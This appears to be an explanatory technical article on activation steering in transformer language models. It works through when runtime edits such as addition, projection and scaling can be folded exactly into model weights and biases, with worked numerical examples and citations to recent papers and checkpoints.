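# Activation steering in model weights and at inference time: when the results are comparable

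## What activation steering is, and the two ways to apply it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A researcher finds a pattern in these numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering briefly, and then strengthens or weakens that pattern. The usual alternatives to steering are rewording the prompt and retraining the model.

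The change can take two forms. A runtime edit changes the model's activations as it runs and leaves its stored parameters unchanged. A weight edit changes the stored parameters once, and the model then produces the changed activations on its own. Researchers often test one form, and readers assume the other would have had the same effect. Whether it would depends on how the model passes information from layer to layer and from token to token.

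### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B) and sends that vector through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block, which many papers call the feed-forward network, processes each token on its own. Neither block replaces the token's vector: each computes an update and adds it. The vector is therefore a running sum, and researchers call it the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model behind a behaviour, write one layer as two additions:

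x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the vector for one token as it enters the layer, although attention also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. The survey leaves normalisation out of these equations. Normalisation rescales the vector before each block uses it, and all real models have some version of it. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer for one token.

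Each block ends by multiplying by a matrix, called an output matrix, and the product goes straight into the residual stream. Llama-style models have one output matrix at the end of attention (`o_proj` in the weight files) and one at the end of the MLP (`down_proj`). The embedding table, which supplies the first vector for each token, also writes to the stream. Some models add a bias term after the multiplication, so the block's output is Wz + b, where W is the output matrix and z is the vector it multiplies. Because b is the same for every token, it can store a constant push in the weights, but many current models have no bias terms.

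The residual stream is a sum, so a vector added at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless later blocks cancel it. An edit at a single layer can therefore change the model's final answer.

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) gives the standard account of text generation, which has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, feeding each token back in to produce the next. Attention needs two vectors from every earlier token: a key, which determines how much weight the token gets, and a value, which is the content that attention copies from it. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text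 (*PrefillShare*, 2026), and prefill fills the first part of it. An edit during prefill can therefore change the cached keys and values and affect every token of the answer, even if the edit stops when the answer begins.

### Finding a direction from two sets of prompts

To steer a model, a researcher needs a direction, which is a vector in activation space associated with the target behaviour. The most common way to find one is to compare the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Response brevity is a convenient example because anyone can check the result by counting tokens.

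Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a set of 408 prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain how search engines work." They ran prompts from this set with and without an extra instruction: "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble." At each layer they recorded the residual-stream activation at one token position, averaged over each set, and subtracted:

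v = (mean activation, brief-answer prompts) − (mean activation, long-answer prompts)

d = v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so d has length one. The procedure gives one direction per layer, and the researcher must choose among them.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the brief-answer prompts average (5, 4) and the long-answer prompts average (2, 4), then the difference v is (3, 0), and dividing v by its length gives d, which is (1, 0). This removes the length, 3, which is the distance from the average long-answer activation to the average brief-answer one. Some papers keep the raw difference and others normalise it, so a strength of 2 may change activations by different amounts in different papers.

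Subtracting the averages works because it cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topic and chat format. Matching the prompts one for one helps. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this with verbose and terse versions of each prompt to find a direction for the length of a model's written-out reasoning. Matching doesn't remove every unwanted difference, though. In the brevity example, one set also contains an additional sentence, so the direction may partly reflect the presence of a formatting instruction. The only way to find out whether d governs length is to steer with it and measure the length of the responses.

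Which token to take the activations from is also a choice. Glass and colleagues give it as the last token of the user's turn in their main text, but as the first generated token in their appendix. The two tokens have different activations, so anyone rebuilding the direction would have to try both.

### Addition, projection and scaling

Most uses of a direction rely on three operations. In what follows, h is an activation, d is the direction, and d·h is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and summing the results. Because d has length one, d·h measures how much of h lies along d.

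- **Addition** adds a fixed multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αd.
- **Projection** removes the part of h along the direction: h′ = h − (d·h)d.
- **Scaling** multiplies that part by 1 + a: h′ = h + a(d·h)d.

With d = (1, 0), the part along the direction is just the first number. The table applies each operation to three different activations.

| Operation | h = (3, 4) | h = (0, 4) | h = (−1, 4) |
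|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 2 | (5, 4) | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Projection | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Scaling, a = 0.5 | (4.5, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1.5, 4) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Projection sets every activation's component along d to zero, which is equivalent to scaling with a = −1. Scaling with a positive a does nothing to an activation that has no component along d. Glass and colleagues make this point when they write that amplification cannot induce a feature that was absent beforehand. Scaling with a positive a also pushes a negative component further from zero, so if d is the brevity direction, an activation with a negative component moves away from brevity.

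They still used scaling for brevity, with a different strength at each layer. An automatic search chose the strengths to shorten answers while keeping the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original. In early tests, a uniform a = 1 had produced degenerate text. Averaged over five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, answers fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. All the test prompts ended with an instruction to be brief, including those behind the 107.8-token baseline. The result is therefore good evidence that the edit makes a model comply more fully with a request for brevity, but much weaker evidence about ordinary prompts, where the component that scaling multiplies may be small or point the other way.

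Terminology in this area is unsettled, so a method's formula is a safer guide than its name. Glass and colleagues call addition "offset steering", while Zhang and colleagues classify it as "vector arithmetic". Zhang and colleagues use "scaling" for multiplying a whole activation or a single unit, and also for finer adjustments.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers changed the sentiment of generated text by fixing the value of a single unit as early as 2017, according to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), but the present practice dates from 2023. That year, Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in a paper whose later version is titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient",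 and added the result to the residual stream at one layer. They described such vectors as "virtual bias terms". Independently, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted the outputs of a limited number of attention heads to make models more truthful. This raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. Their method added the same vector at every token position, whereas Turner and colleagues added theirs at only some positions.

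### Runtime edits and weight edits

Most runtime edits use a hook, which is code that intercepts an activation at a chosen point, changes it and passes it on. In a typical recent example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds α times a unit direction to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position, while the model generates. The control is a run with α set to zero, which is equivalent to running the unedited model.

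The main advantage of steering at runtime is that one can turn the edit off, reverse its sign, quickly try different strengths or confine it to certain tokens, all without changing the stored model. *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, an IBM documentation page for a steering toolkit, lists options to steer all tokens, only those after the prompt, the last few, or those from a set position onwards. Ostermann and colleagues recommend activation edits where a change should be conditional or temporary, and weight changes where it should be global and lasting. They were writing about changing weights through training, but their reasoning also applies to steering edits stored in the weights.

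The drawback of steering at inference time is that the serving software has to support it. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, does not by itself let users change internal activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that lets them do so and set the vector, layers and strength for each request.

Estimates of how much runtime steering slows a model vary a lot. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible overhead for fixed vectors on two Gemma-2 models, in both prefill and generation. zhengxuanzenwu reports a generation time about 1.8 times the normal one for a runtime version of the truthfulness edit, in the Hugging Face repository *intervenable honest llama2 chat 7B*. Adding a few vectors per token takes very little arithmetic, so most of that slowdown probably comes from the surrounding library, and the 1.8 figure shouldn't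 be generalized to all runtime steering.

People choose weight edits mainly to avoid the hooks and custom inference code that runtime steering needs. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) makes this case most clearly: a weight edit produces a standard checkpoint (the file of parameters that users download and run), which works with existing serving software, compression tools and distribution formats. Someone who releases a model publicly has a further reason to edit the weights, since a runtime edit reaches only those users who install it.

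The truthfulness edit also exists in this form. *honest llama2 chat 7B*, uploaded by the Hugging Face user likenneth, who co-wrote the original paper, is a full Llama-2 checkpoint with the intervention built in. The runtime repository, by contrast, holds about 0.14 megabytes of vectors, which users load on top of a model they already have. Users load the full checkpoint with the usual library calls, but the sample code also turns on an option that allows the repository's own Python code to run, so a checkpoint with a built-in edit is not always an ordinary one.

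Editing the weights gives less fine control than steering at inference time. The edit acts on every token the model processes, in both the prompt and the answer, and each steering strength needs its own set of parameters. The edit can be reversed. The sample code in *Implementing activation steering*, a practical guide to the various methods, edits a bias term and then restores the saved original, but this requires a copy of the original values, which a downstream user may not have.

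### What a result with one form says about the other

The brevity figures above came from a weight edit. Would a runtime edit with the same direction and strengths also cut answers from 107.8 tokens to 60.7? More generally, what can a reader conclude about one form from a result obtained with the other?

Papers use the word "steering" differently. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for runtime edits that leave the weights unchanged. Glass and colleagues use it for both runtime edits and weight edits, and call theirs "embedded steering". A reader can't tell from the word alone which form a paper used, and the paper may well have used both, with a runtime edit to pick the direction and a weight edit for the results it reports.

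The two forms are interchangeable if they produce the same activations at every layer and every token, because then the model's outputs must match too. Whether that is possible depends first on the operation. *Implementing activation steering* builds addition into the weights by changing a bias term, and Zhu and Khalili's formulas likewise put the constant part of an edit into the bias. Glass and colleagues say addition "cannot be absorbed into weights", but they reach a different conclusion because their equations leave out bias terms.

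## Working out whether an edit can be written exactly into the weights

An output matrix W, with a bias term b if the model has one, turns its input z into Wz + b. Suppose a runtime edit multiplies this output by a fixed matrix M and then adds a fixed vector c. Multiplying out gives

M(Wz + b) + c = (MW)z + (Mb + c)

A model that stores W′ = MW and b′ = Mb + c therefore produces the edited output by itself for any z. Engineers call this folding the edit into the weights. All three basic operations are affine, meaning that they multiply by M and then add c. Below, ddᵀ is the matrix that turns an activation h into (d·h)d, the part of h along the direction d, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged.

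| Operation | M | c |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | I | αd |
| Projection | I − ddᵀ | 0 |
| Scaling | I + a·ddᵀ | 0 |

Most runtime edits act on the residual stream, which is a running sum rather than the output of one matrix. A hook that multiplies the stream by M also multiplies the older part of that sum, which arrives by the "skip path", a plain copy that has no weights. Whether an edit to the stream folds exactly into the weights therefore depends on what it does to the older part. Addition leaves the older part unchanged, projection changes it only the first time, and scaling changes it every time.

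### Projection

For a single block without a bias, the edited output is (I − ddᵀ)Wz = W′z, where W′ = W − d(dᵀW). Each column of W loses its component along d, so the block's output has no component in that direction. W′ differs from W by a rank-one matrix, which changes the output only along d, by an amount that depends on z.

The full weight edit makes the same change to everything that writes to the stream: the token embedding, every attention and MLP output matrix, any bias terms on those matrices, and the position-embedding table in older models that have one. The model to compare it with has unedited weights and a hook that projects the stream after the embedding and after every block.

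1. After the embedding, both models hold the same vector, with nothing along d.
2. The first block reads the same vector in both models, so it computes the same z. The weight-edited model adds W′z. The hooked model adds Wz and then projects the whole sum, but the older part of the sum has nothing left to remove, so the result is again the old vector plus W′z.
3. The next block therefore also reads the same vector in both models, and so on to the last layer.

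The argument depends only on each block receiving identical inputs and on projecting twice having the same effect as projecting once, so it holds however complex or nonlinear the blocks are inside. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, state this equivalence between projecting activations and editing the matrices and output biases that write to the stream.

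The software library TransformerLens uses the same identity for a different purpose. Some models normalise a vector by first subtracting the mean of its entries from each entry. According to the code comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), this centring deletes one direction of the stream and is equivalent to centring every weight matrix that writes to the stream.

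Editing the weights matches removing a direction with hooks at inference time only if the direction is the same at every layer. If layer 5 uses one direction and layer 6 another, a hook at layer 6 removes the layer-6 direction from everything written to the residual stream so far, while the edited layer-6 matrices remove it only from what layer 6 writes.

The embedding is easy to forget. Glass and colleagues list it in a footnote among the matrices that typically write to the stream, but in their appendix they edit only `o_proj` and `down_proj`. If a token's embedding has a component of 0.2 along d and the edit leaves out the embedding table, that 0.2 stays in the stream through every layer. It may be too small to matter, but the edit is no longer the same as projecting d out of the stream at every layer.

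Editing the embedding can also change the final scores over the vocabulary, because some models use the same table to embed tokens and to compute those scores. The final normalisation multiplies each entry of the last activation by a learned number, which can bring back a little of d. Once projected, the table ignores this component, which the original table would have used in the scores. Giving the model two separate tables, and editing only the one for embedding, avoids this.

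#### Projecting at one layer only

Many runtime experiments project the stream at a single layer. Editing that layer's matrices does not reproduce this projection. For example, suppose a model has three layers that each write 1 unit along d, whatever happens earlier in the model, and an embedding that contributes nothing along d. The unedited stream then holds 1, 2 and 3 units along d after the first, second and third layers.

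A hook that projects the stream after layer 2 removes both units present at that point, so the stream holds 1, 0 and 1 units after layers 1, 2 and 3. Editing layer 2's matrices removes only the unit that layer 2 writes, so the stream holds 1, 1 and 2.

Editing the matrices of layers 1 and 2 gives 0, 0 and 1, which looks right from layer 2 onwards. But this agreement depends on the assumption that later writes don't change when earlier ones do. In a real model, layer 2 would read a stream without layer 1's contribution along d, so its output would change, including in directions other than d. Projecting the stream at every layer can be written exactly into the weights, but projecting it at only one layer generally can't, unless one inserts a new matrix on the skip path, which makes the architecture non-standard.

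### Scaling

The difference grows when the edit weakens or strengthens a direction without removing it. With the same three layers and a factor of one half (a = −0.5 in the scaling formula), the weight edit halves what each layer writes, while the runtime edit halves the whole stream after every layer.

| Units along d | Unedited | Weight edit | Runtime edit on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
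| After layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After layer 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 |

The values in the runtime column come from the hook halving the running total after each addition: (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, then (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, then (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. The hook halves layer 1's contribution three times, leaving an eighth of it.

The two forms differ much more with more layers. After ten layers, the weight edit leaves 5 units and the repeated runtime edit leaves just under 1. The gap is larger for amplification because the repeated factor compounds. With a factor of 1.5, ten layers leave 15 units under the weight edit and about 170 under the runtime edit. These figures are not predictions, since real models react to such changes, but they show why a strength that works well in one form may break the model in the other.

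Factors of one eighth, one quarter and one half for layers 1, 2 and 3 make the weight version match the runtime version's final amount of 0.875, but they don't make the two versions equivalent. After layer 1, the stream holds 0.125 units in the weight version and 0.5 in the runtime version, so layers 2 and 3 receive different vectors.

Scaling can be folded exactly into the weights when the hook acts on each block's output before the model adds it to the stream. The hook then leaves what was already in the stream unchanged, so W′ = (I + a·ddᵀ)W reproduces its effect, with the same change to any bias. A hook can also match a weight edit that uses one factor throughout, including on the embedding. It does this by giving each block and the final scoring step a scaled copy of the stream to read, while leaving the stream itself unchanged.

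Glass and colleagues write the runtime counterpart of their weight edit as the usual scaling formula, but they use h both for a layer's activation and, in the derivation, for Wz, the contribution of one matrix. The formula is exact for Wz but wrong for the activation. A runtime edit should therefore reproduce their brevity result if it hooks the output of each attention and MLP block separately, with that block's own strength. The strengths differ a lot between blocks. Attention and MLP have separate schedules, each of which peaks at one layer, falls linearly to a minimum on either side, and is zero beyond that. Using the same numbers in a hook on the whole residual stream would be a different experiment.

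### Addition and bias terms

If a hook adds αd to the stream after layer 10 at every token, you can write the same edit into the weights by adding αd to the bias of layer 10's MLP output matrix, so that b′ = b + αd. The stream after layer 10 is then the stream before the MLP plus Wz + b + αd, which is exactly what the hook produces. The skip path doesn't affect this, because adding αd leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Additions at several layers can each go into their own layer's bias, and they accumulate identically in both forms.

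Glass and colleagues conclude that an addition cannot be folded into the weights. This is true of matrices alone, because when z is all zeros, W′z is zero for every W′, so no matrix can output αd. Their conclusion fits common practice with Llama models, which usually come without bias terms, but it does not hold for addition in general, because a bias term can supply αd.

*Implementing activation steering* takes an intermediate position, saying that one can steer by editing a bias in an attention or MLP layer but not in the residual stream. The stream has no bias of its own, but an output matrix's bias is added directly to it, so that bias has the same effect as one on the stream.

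The guide also derives a way to fold an addition into the linear layer that takes the steered vector as input. If a hook adds v to that input, the layer computes W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv), so the new bias is b + Wv. This is also exact, but only for that layer. In a Llama-style model, three matrices take the normalised input to attention and two take the input to the MLP, so each needs its own bias term Wv. If v is added after the normalisation step, it affects only that block, whereas a vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer.

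#### Models without biases

Sebastian Raschka notes that modern Llama-style models often omit biases from the large attention and MLP projections, though some families keep learned offsets elsewhere. Llama omits them only by default. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.2-3B / configuration_llama.py* has two settings, `attention_bias` and `mlp_bias`, that turn them on. Enabling `mlp_bias` adds a bias to all three MLP matrices in every layer, including `down_proj`. One can then set every added bias to zero except the one that holds αd. The checkpoint has slightly more parameters but still uses the standard architecture code. Serving software that ignored the setting would load the model and drop the edit without warning, so it's worth checking that the software supports it.

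Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2, have a bias on the value vectors but none on the attention output matrix. A value bias can also add a constant vector to the stream. Attention takes a weighted average of earlier tokens' values, with weights that sum to one, so a constant added to every value comes out of the average unchanged. The output matrix then maps it to a constant in the stream. Getting αd requires solving for the value bias that the output matrix maps to αd. There may be no solution in models where several heads share one set of values, because the value bias has fewer numbers than the stream has dimensions and can only produce some directions.

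An edit that adds αd to the residual stream before layer 1 needs no bias, because adding αd to every row of the token embedding has the same effect. This works even when the model reuses the embedding table to compute its final scores, because the change shifts every token's score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is not equivalent to adding the vector at layer 10, since layers 1 to 9 would also process it.

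The other kind fixes the stream's component along d at a constant value k at every layer. A runtime hook projects d out of the stream and then adds kd, after the embedding and after every block. The weight edit projects d out of everything that writes to the stream and then adds kd to each row of the embedding table, so the component starts at k and no block can change it. The two forms match exactly, by the same step-by-step argument as for projection.

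Outside these cases, a model with no biases and no setting to add them can only approximate the edit, for example with a rank-one change that uses a nearly constant entry of z as a hidden bias.

#### The "honest LLaMA" models

People had built additions into Llama models well before this disagreement. The truthfulness edit of Li and colleagues shifts the outputs of selected attention heads before the attention output matrix W combines them. If z is the vector of head outputs in one layer and s is the vector of shifts, with zeros for the unchanged heads, then W(z + s) = Wz + Ws. The product Ws is the same for every token, so it can be added to the bias of `o_proj`. Li and colleagues give this formula in the original paper.

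jujipotle, in *honest_llama_7B*, gives the settings of one published checkpoint made this way: a strength of 15 on the top 48 attention heads. This strength is not in the units used for addition so far. It multiplies the typical spread of each head's activations along that head's direction, so 15 here does not mean 15 times a vector of length one. Like likenneth's earlier checkpoint, it comes with loading code that permits custom Python, probably because the standard Llama code had no setting for an attention output bias when likenneth released that earlier model in July 2023.

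The built-in models and the runtime edit are algebraically equivalent only if they edit the same tokens, and they don't, so their scores can differ. In an August 2024 note in likenneth's code repository *honest_llama*, Justin Ji warns that the two are not "exactly a one-to-one comparison", because they differ slightly in when they edit the activations. The biases also act on the prompt, so Ji suggests switching them on only after the prompt to match the original method more closely. By that account, the usual description of the method as adding its vector at every token position fits the built-in models better than the original runtime edit.

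The runtime package for Llama-2-chat shows the difference most clearly. According to the same repository, zhengxuanzenwu made it by copying the bias terms from likenneth's checkpoint. The vectors are therefore identical, but the runtime version adds them at every decoding step and not on the prompt. Apart from rounding, any difference in behaviour should come from the checkpoint also adding them to the prompt tokens.

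This limits what we can conclude from the published scores. Li and colleagues reported their TruthfulQA gain for the runtime edit on Alpaca, which is not one of these checkpoints. likenneth's repository also records replication scores for Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, and Ji's warning applies to comparisons between those. A gap between a runtime score and a built-in score would not show that folding had failed, because the two versions also differ in whether they steer the prompt tokens. A fairer test would set IBM's runtime version to steer all tokens and compare it with the biases that hold the same vectors.

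### Edits that adapt to the activation

Unlike addition, some edits depend on the activation's current value, and these usually have to run at inference time. WAQS, which Zhu and Khalili published in October 2026, is an exception.

It starts from a probe, which is a small classifier that takes an activation x and returns a score for how strongly some concept is present. To steer, one moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient of the score. A linear probe has the form w·x + b, and its gradient is w at every point, so steering with it is plain addition. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic probe instead:

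f(x) = xᵀQx + w·x + b

Here Q is a symmetric matrix. The gradient is 2Qx + w, which depends on x, and the steered activation is

x′ = x + α(2Qx + w) = (I + 2αQ)x + αw

This edit is affine, with M = I + 2αQ and c = αw, so it folds into the weights and bias like any other affine edit: W′ = (I + 2αQ)W and b′ = (I + 2αQ)b + αw.

A one-dimensional example shows how this edit differs from adding a constant. Let f(x) = −0.25x² + x, which is highest at x = 2, and let α = 1. The gradient is −0.5x + 1, so a gradient step gives x′ = 0.5x + 1. An activation of 0 moves up to 1, an activation of 2 stays the same, and an activation of 4 moves down to 3. The edit moves activations towards 2 using only a multiplication and an addition.

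Zhu and Khalili also prove that a smooth probe leads to an affine edit only if it is a polynomial of degree two or lower. If x + α∇f(x) is affine, then ∇f(x) is affine too, so the second derivatives of f are constant and f is at most quadratic. Steering by the gradient of a cubic probe or a small neural network therefore can't be folded into a linear layer. All three basic operations are special cases of the quadratic probe. The score d·x gives addition, ½(d·x)² gives scaling, and −½(d·x)² with α = 1 gives projection.

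For activations with 4,096 entries, Q would have about 16.8 million numbers, so the method builds Q from a few pairs of vectors. With a single pair on Llama-2-7B, it scored 20.43% on TruthfulQA (the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones), compared with 18.82% for adding a difference-of-means vector and 13.28% for a linear probe. To test whether adaptation was responsible, Zhu and Khalili replaced the gradient with its average over the training activations, which turns the edit back into addition, and the score fell to 13.47%. This is fairly good evidence that the gain over a linear probe came from adaptation rather than a better average direction, though the gain over the difference of means is small.

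The evidence for exact folding is algebraic. The paper compares the speed of the folded and runtime forms. On Llama-3.1-8B, the folded model generated 2,636.7 tokens per second, the same as the unedited model, while a runtime linear edit generated 2,629.1. The paper doesn't compare the folded model's answers with those from the same quadratic edit applied at runtime.

Their formulas also leave some details unresolved. The constant αw needs a bias, which Llama models lack by default, so their promise of a standard checkpoint that works everywhere depends on the bias settings described above. The same constant appears in their version for RMSNorm, the normalisation step in Llama models, which has no bias either. RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. If Q is diagonal, the multiplying part of the edit folds into those learned numbers,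 but the constant has to go into the biases of the matrices that take the result as input. When they fold an edit into the matrix that takes the MLP's input, they name only `W_up`, but in a Llama-style MLP the gate matrix takes the same input and needs the same change.

They are also inconsistent about the residual stream. In their discussion, they say that steering the stream directly generally requires a runtime edit, because the skip path has no matrix to hold M. In their appendix, they report tests at seven positions, three of them in the stream, and conclude that folding works at all of them. The discussion is right, because unless Q is zero, M also changes the older part of the sum, which is the same problem as with scaling. The stream results in the appendix may well be sound as steering results, but they can't be evidence of exact folding.

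### Normalisation after a block, and mixture-of-experts layers

In Llama-style models, each block normalises its own copy of the stream before using it. This doesn't interfere with folding an edit into the weights, because if the weight edit and the inference-time edit produce the same stream, they also produce the same normalised copy. Some other models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the output matrix doesn't alone determine what the block adds.

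Suppose a block computes (3, 4), and the normalisation divides by the length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). With d = (1, 0), a hook that projects d out of the normalised output leaves (0, 0.8). Projecting d out of the output matrix instead makes the block compute (0, 4), which the normalisation divides by its length, 4, to give (0, 1). Both methods remove the direction, but the weight edit also makes the rest of the output 25% larger. The learned multipliers add another error because they scale each entry by a different amount, which can introduce a small component along d into a vector that had none.

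Scaling has the same problem. For addition, a bias on the output matrix comes before the normalisation, so its effect on the stream varies with the size of the rest of the output. An exact fold has to go into the normalisation's own parameters. For projection and scaling, this works only if M is diagonal, which for a single direction means that d has only one nonzero entry. For addition, it works only if the normalisation has a bias, which RMSNorm lacks. An edit to the heads' outputs, before the output matrix, still folds exactly, because the normalisation comes after it whether the edit is made in the weights or at inference time.

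Mixture-of-experts layers are easier. Such a layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a router weight g:

y = g₁W₁z₁ + g₂W₂z₂ + …

Projection and scaling are linear, so My = g₁(MW₁)z₁ + g₂(MW₂)z₂ + …, and the fold is exact whatever the router weights are. It has to cover every expert, including any that process all tokens. An expert left out because the router rarely selects it will still write along d when it is selected, and that may happen only on unusual prompts that a short test misses.

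If every expert has αd in its output bias, the layer adds (g₁ + g₂ + …)αd, where g₁, g₂, … are the weights of the chosen experts. This equals αd only if those weights sum to one, which isn't the case in all models. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the layer adds 0.8αd, and the amount changes from token to token. Putting αd only in the bias of an expert that handles every token with a fixed weight of one avoids the problem.

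### Edits with no exact weight form

An edit can be written exactly into a linear layer only if it is affine. This can be checked numerically, because an affine edit maps the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their edited versions. If an edit fails this test for even one pair, no fixed M and c can reproduce it.

An edit that adds 1 to an activation's component along d only when the component is above 1.5 fails the test. It leaves a component of 0 at 0 and changes a component of 2 to 3. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is 1, which the edit leaves unchanged, but the midpoint of the results is 1.5. Any edit applied only past a threshold will also fail.

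Most edits that preserve an activation's length also can't be written exactly into the weights. A common method adds αd and then rescales the result to the activation's original length. With d = (1, 0) and α = 1, this sends (0, 1) to about (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 3) to about (0.95, 2.85). A fixed matrix and bias would send the original midpoint, (0, 2), to the midpoint of those results, about (0.83, 1.78), but the edit sends it to about (0.89, 1.79). Rotating every activation by the same angle is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which can be folded exactly into an output matrix. The problem arises when the angle or the rescaling depends on the activation, as when the edit aims to bring every activation to the same final angle.

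Restricting an edit to certain tokens raises a different problem. The edit may be affine wherever it applies, but the model uses the same W and b for every token. If the same z occurs once in the prompt and once in the answer, a folded model applies the same transformation to both, while a hook can edit one and skip the other.

| Runtime edit | What prevents an exact fold | Closest edit that does fold |
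|---|---|---|
| Any edit at some token positions only | All tokens share the same W and b | The same edit at every token |
| An edit that switches on above a threshold | The formula changes at the threshold | The edit without the threshold |
| Addition followed by rescaling to the original length | The rescaling depends on the activation | Plain addition |
| Rotation to a set final angle | The angle of rotation depends on the activation | Rotation by a fixed angle, on a block's output |
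| Steering by the gradient of a probe above degree two | The gradient is not affine | A quadratic probe, on a block's output |
| Projection of the stream at one layer | The skip path has no weights | Projection at every layer, or of one block's output |
| Scaling of the stream, at one layer or repeatedly | The skip path has no weights | Scaling of each block's output |

The edits in the right-hand column are not guaranteed to approximate those on the left. Plain addition can greatly lengthen an activation where the rescaled version would not, and an edit without its threshold also changes activations on harmless prompts that the threshold would have protected. Someone who needs a weight edit but has tested only a runtime edit from the left-hand column can either switch to the foldable edit and test again from the start, or look for a weight change that approximates the original to first order,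 then accept and measure the error.

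## Translating between trained weight changes and activation edits

Folding starts from a chosen activation edit, whereas training alters many matrices at once, with effects on the activations that differ from token to token. A developer with a fine-tuned model may still want a vector that switches the same behaviour on and off, and a reader of a paper on fine-tuning may want to know what its results imply about steering. Translation between trained weight changes and activation edits is only approximate in these cases, so the size and source of the error matter.

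### What a small weight change shares with a small activation change

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two to first order, which means keeping the terms proportional to a change and dropping those proportional to its square. They use the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate matrix W_g and the up matrix W_u both take h as input, producing g = W_g h and u = W_u h. W_d is the output matrix, `down_proj`.

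If a hook changes h by a small Δh, the MLP's output changes by about

W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

If training changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by about

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

The brackets have the same structure, except that one has W_g Δh where the other has ΔW_g h. The extra term, (ΔW_d)m, comes from the change to the output matrix. Steering the MLP's input has no matching term because it leaves W_d unchanged. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for weight changes that steering before it does not.

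An MLP with a single number in place of each vector and matrix shows how closely a trained weight change resembles an activation edit. If all three weights are 1 and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the output is h² for positive h. Suppose training raises the gate and up weights to 1.05, while a hook on the original model adds 0.1 to h.

| h | Unedited output | With the weight change | With 0.1 added to h |
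|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 17.64 | 16.81 |

The two edits agree only at h = 2, because the weight change is equivalent to adding 0.05h, which varies with the input. Raising W_d from 1 to 1.1 would add roughly another 0.1h² to the output, which also varies. A weight change therefore corresponds to a separate Δh for every token, and a single steering vector can match it only on average.

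This also qualifies the argument for steering after the MLP. Δh has as many entries as the MLP's output, so choosing a new Δh for each token could usually produce any small change in that output from the input side, including (ΔW_d)m. It is harder to do this with one simple rule for all tokens. Adding a fixed vector after the MLP doesn't solve this either, because m varies between tokens.

The approximation also gets worse quickly as edits grow. Adding 0.1 to h = 2 changes the output by 0.41, and the first-order formula gives 0.4. Adding 1 changes the output by 5, but the formula gives 4. Making the edit ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger, so the analysis is of little use for steering at the high strengths some experiments use.

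### Why Adila and colleagues steer after the whole layer

Adila and colleagues edit the residual stream after a whole layer, including its attention and MLP, has added its output. They call this point the post-block output. Their target is the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, and some of that difference arrives through attention and the skip path. In a Llama model working on Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns by common sense, the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as large as the layer's full output. They take this as evidence that an edit to the MLP's output would miss a lot of the difference. But the figure compares the sizes of outputs, and the share of the fine-tuning change that passes through the MLP may differ.

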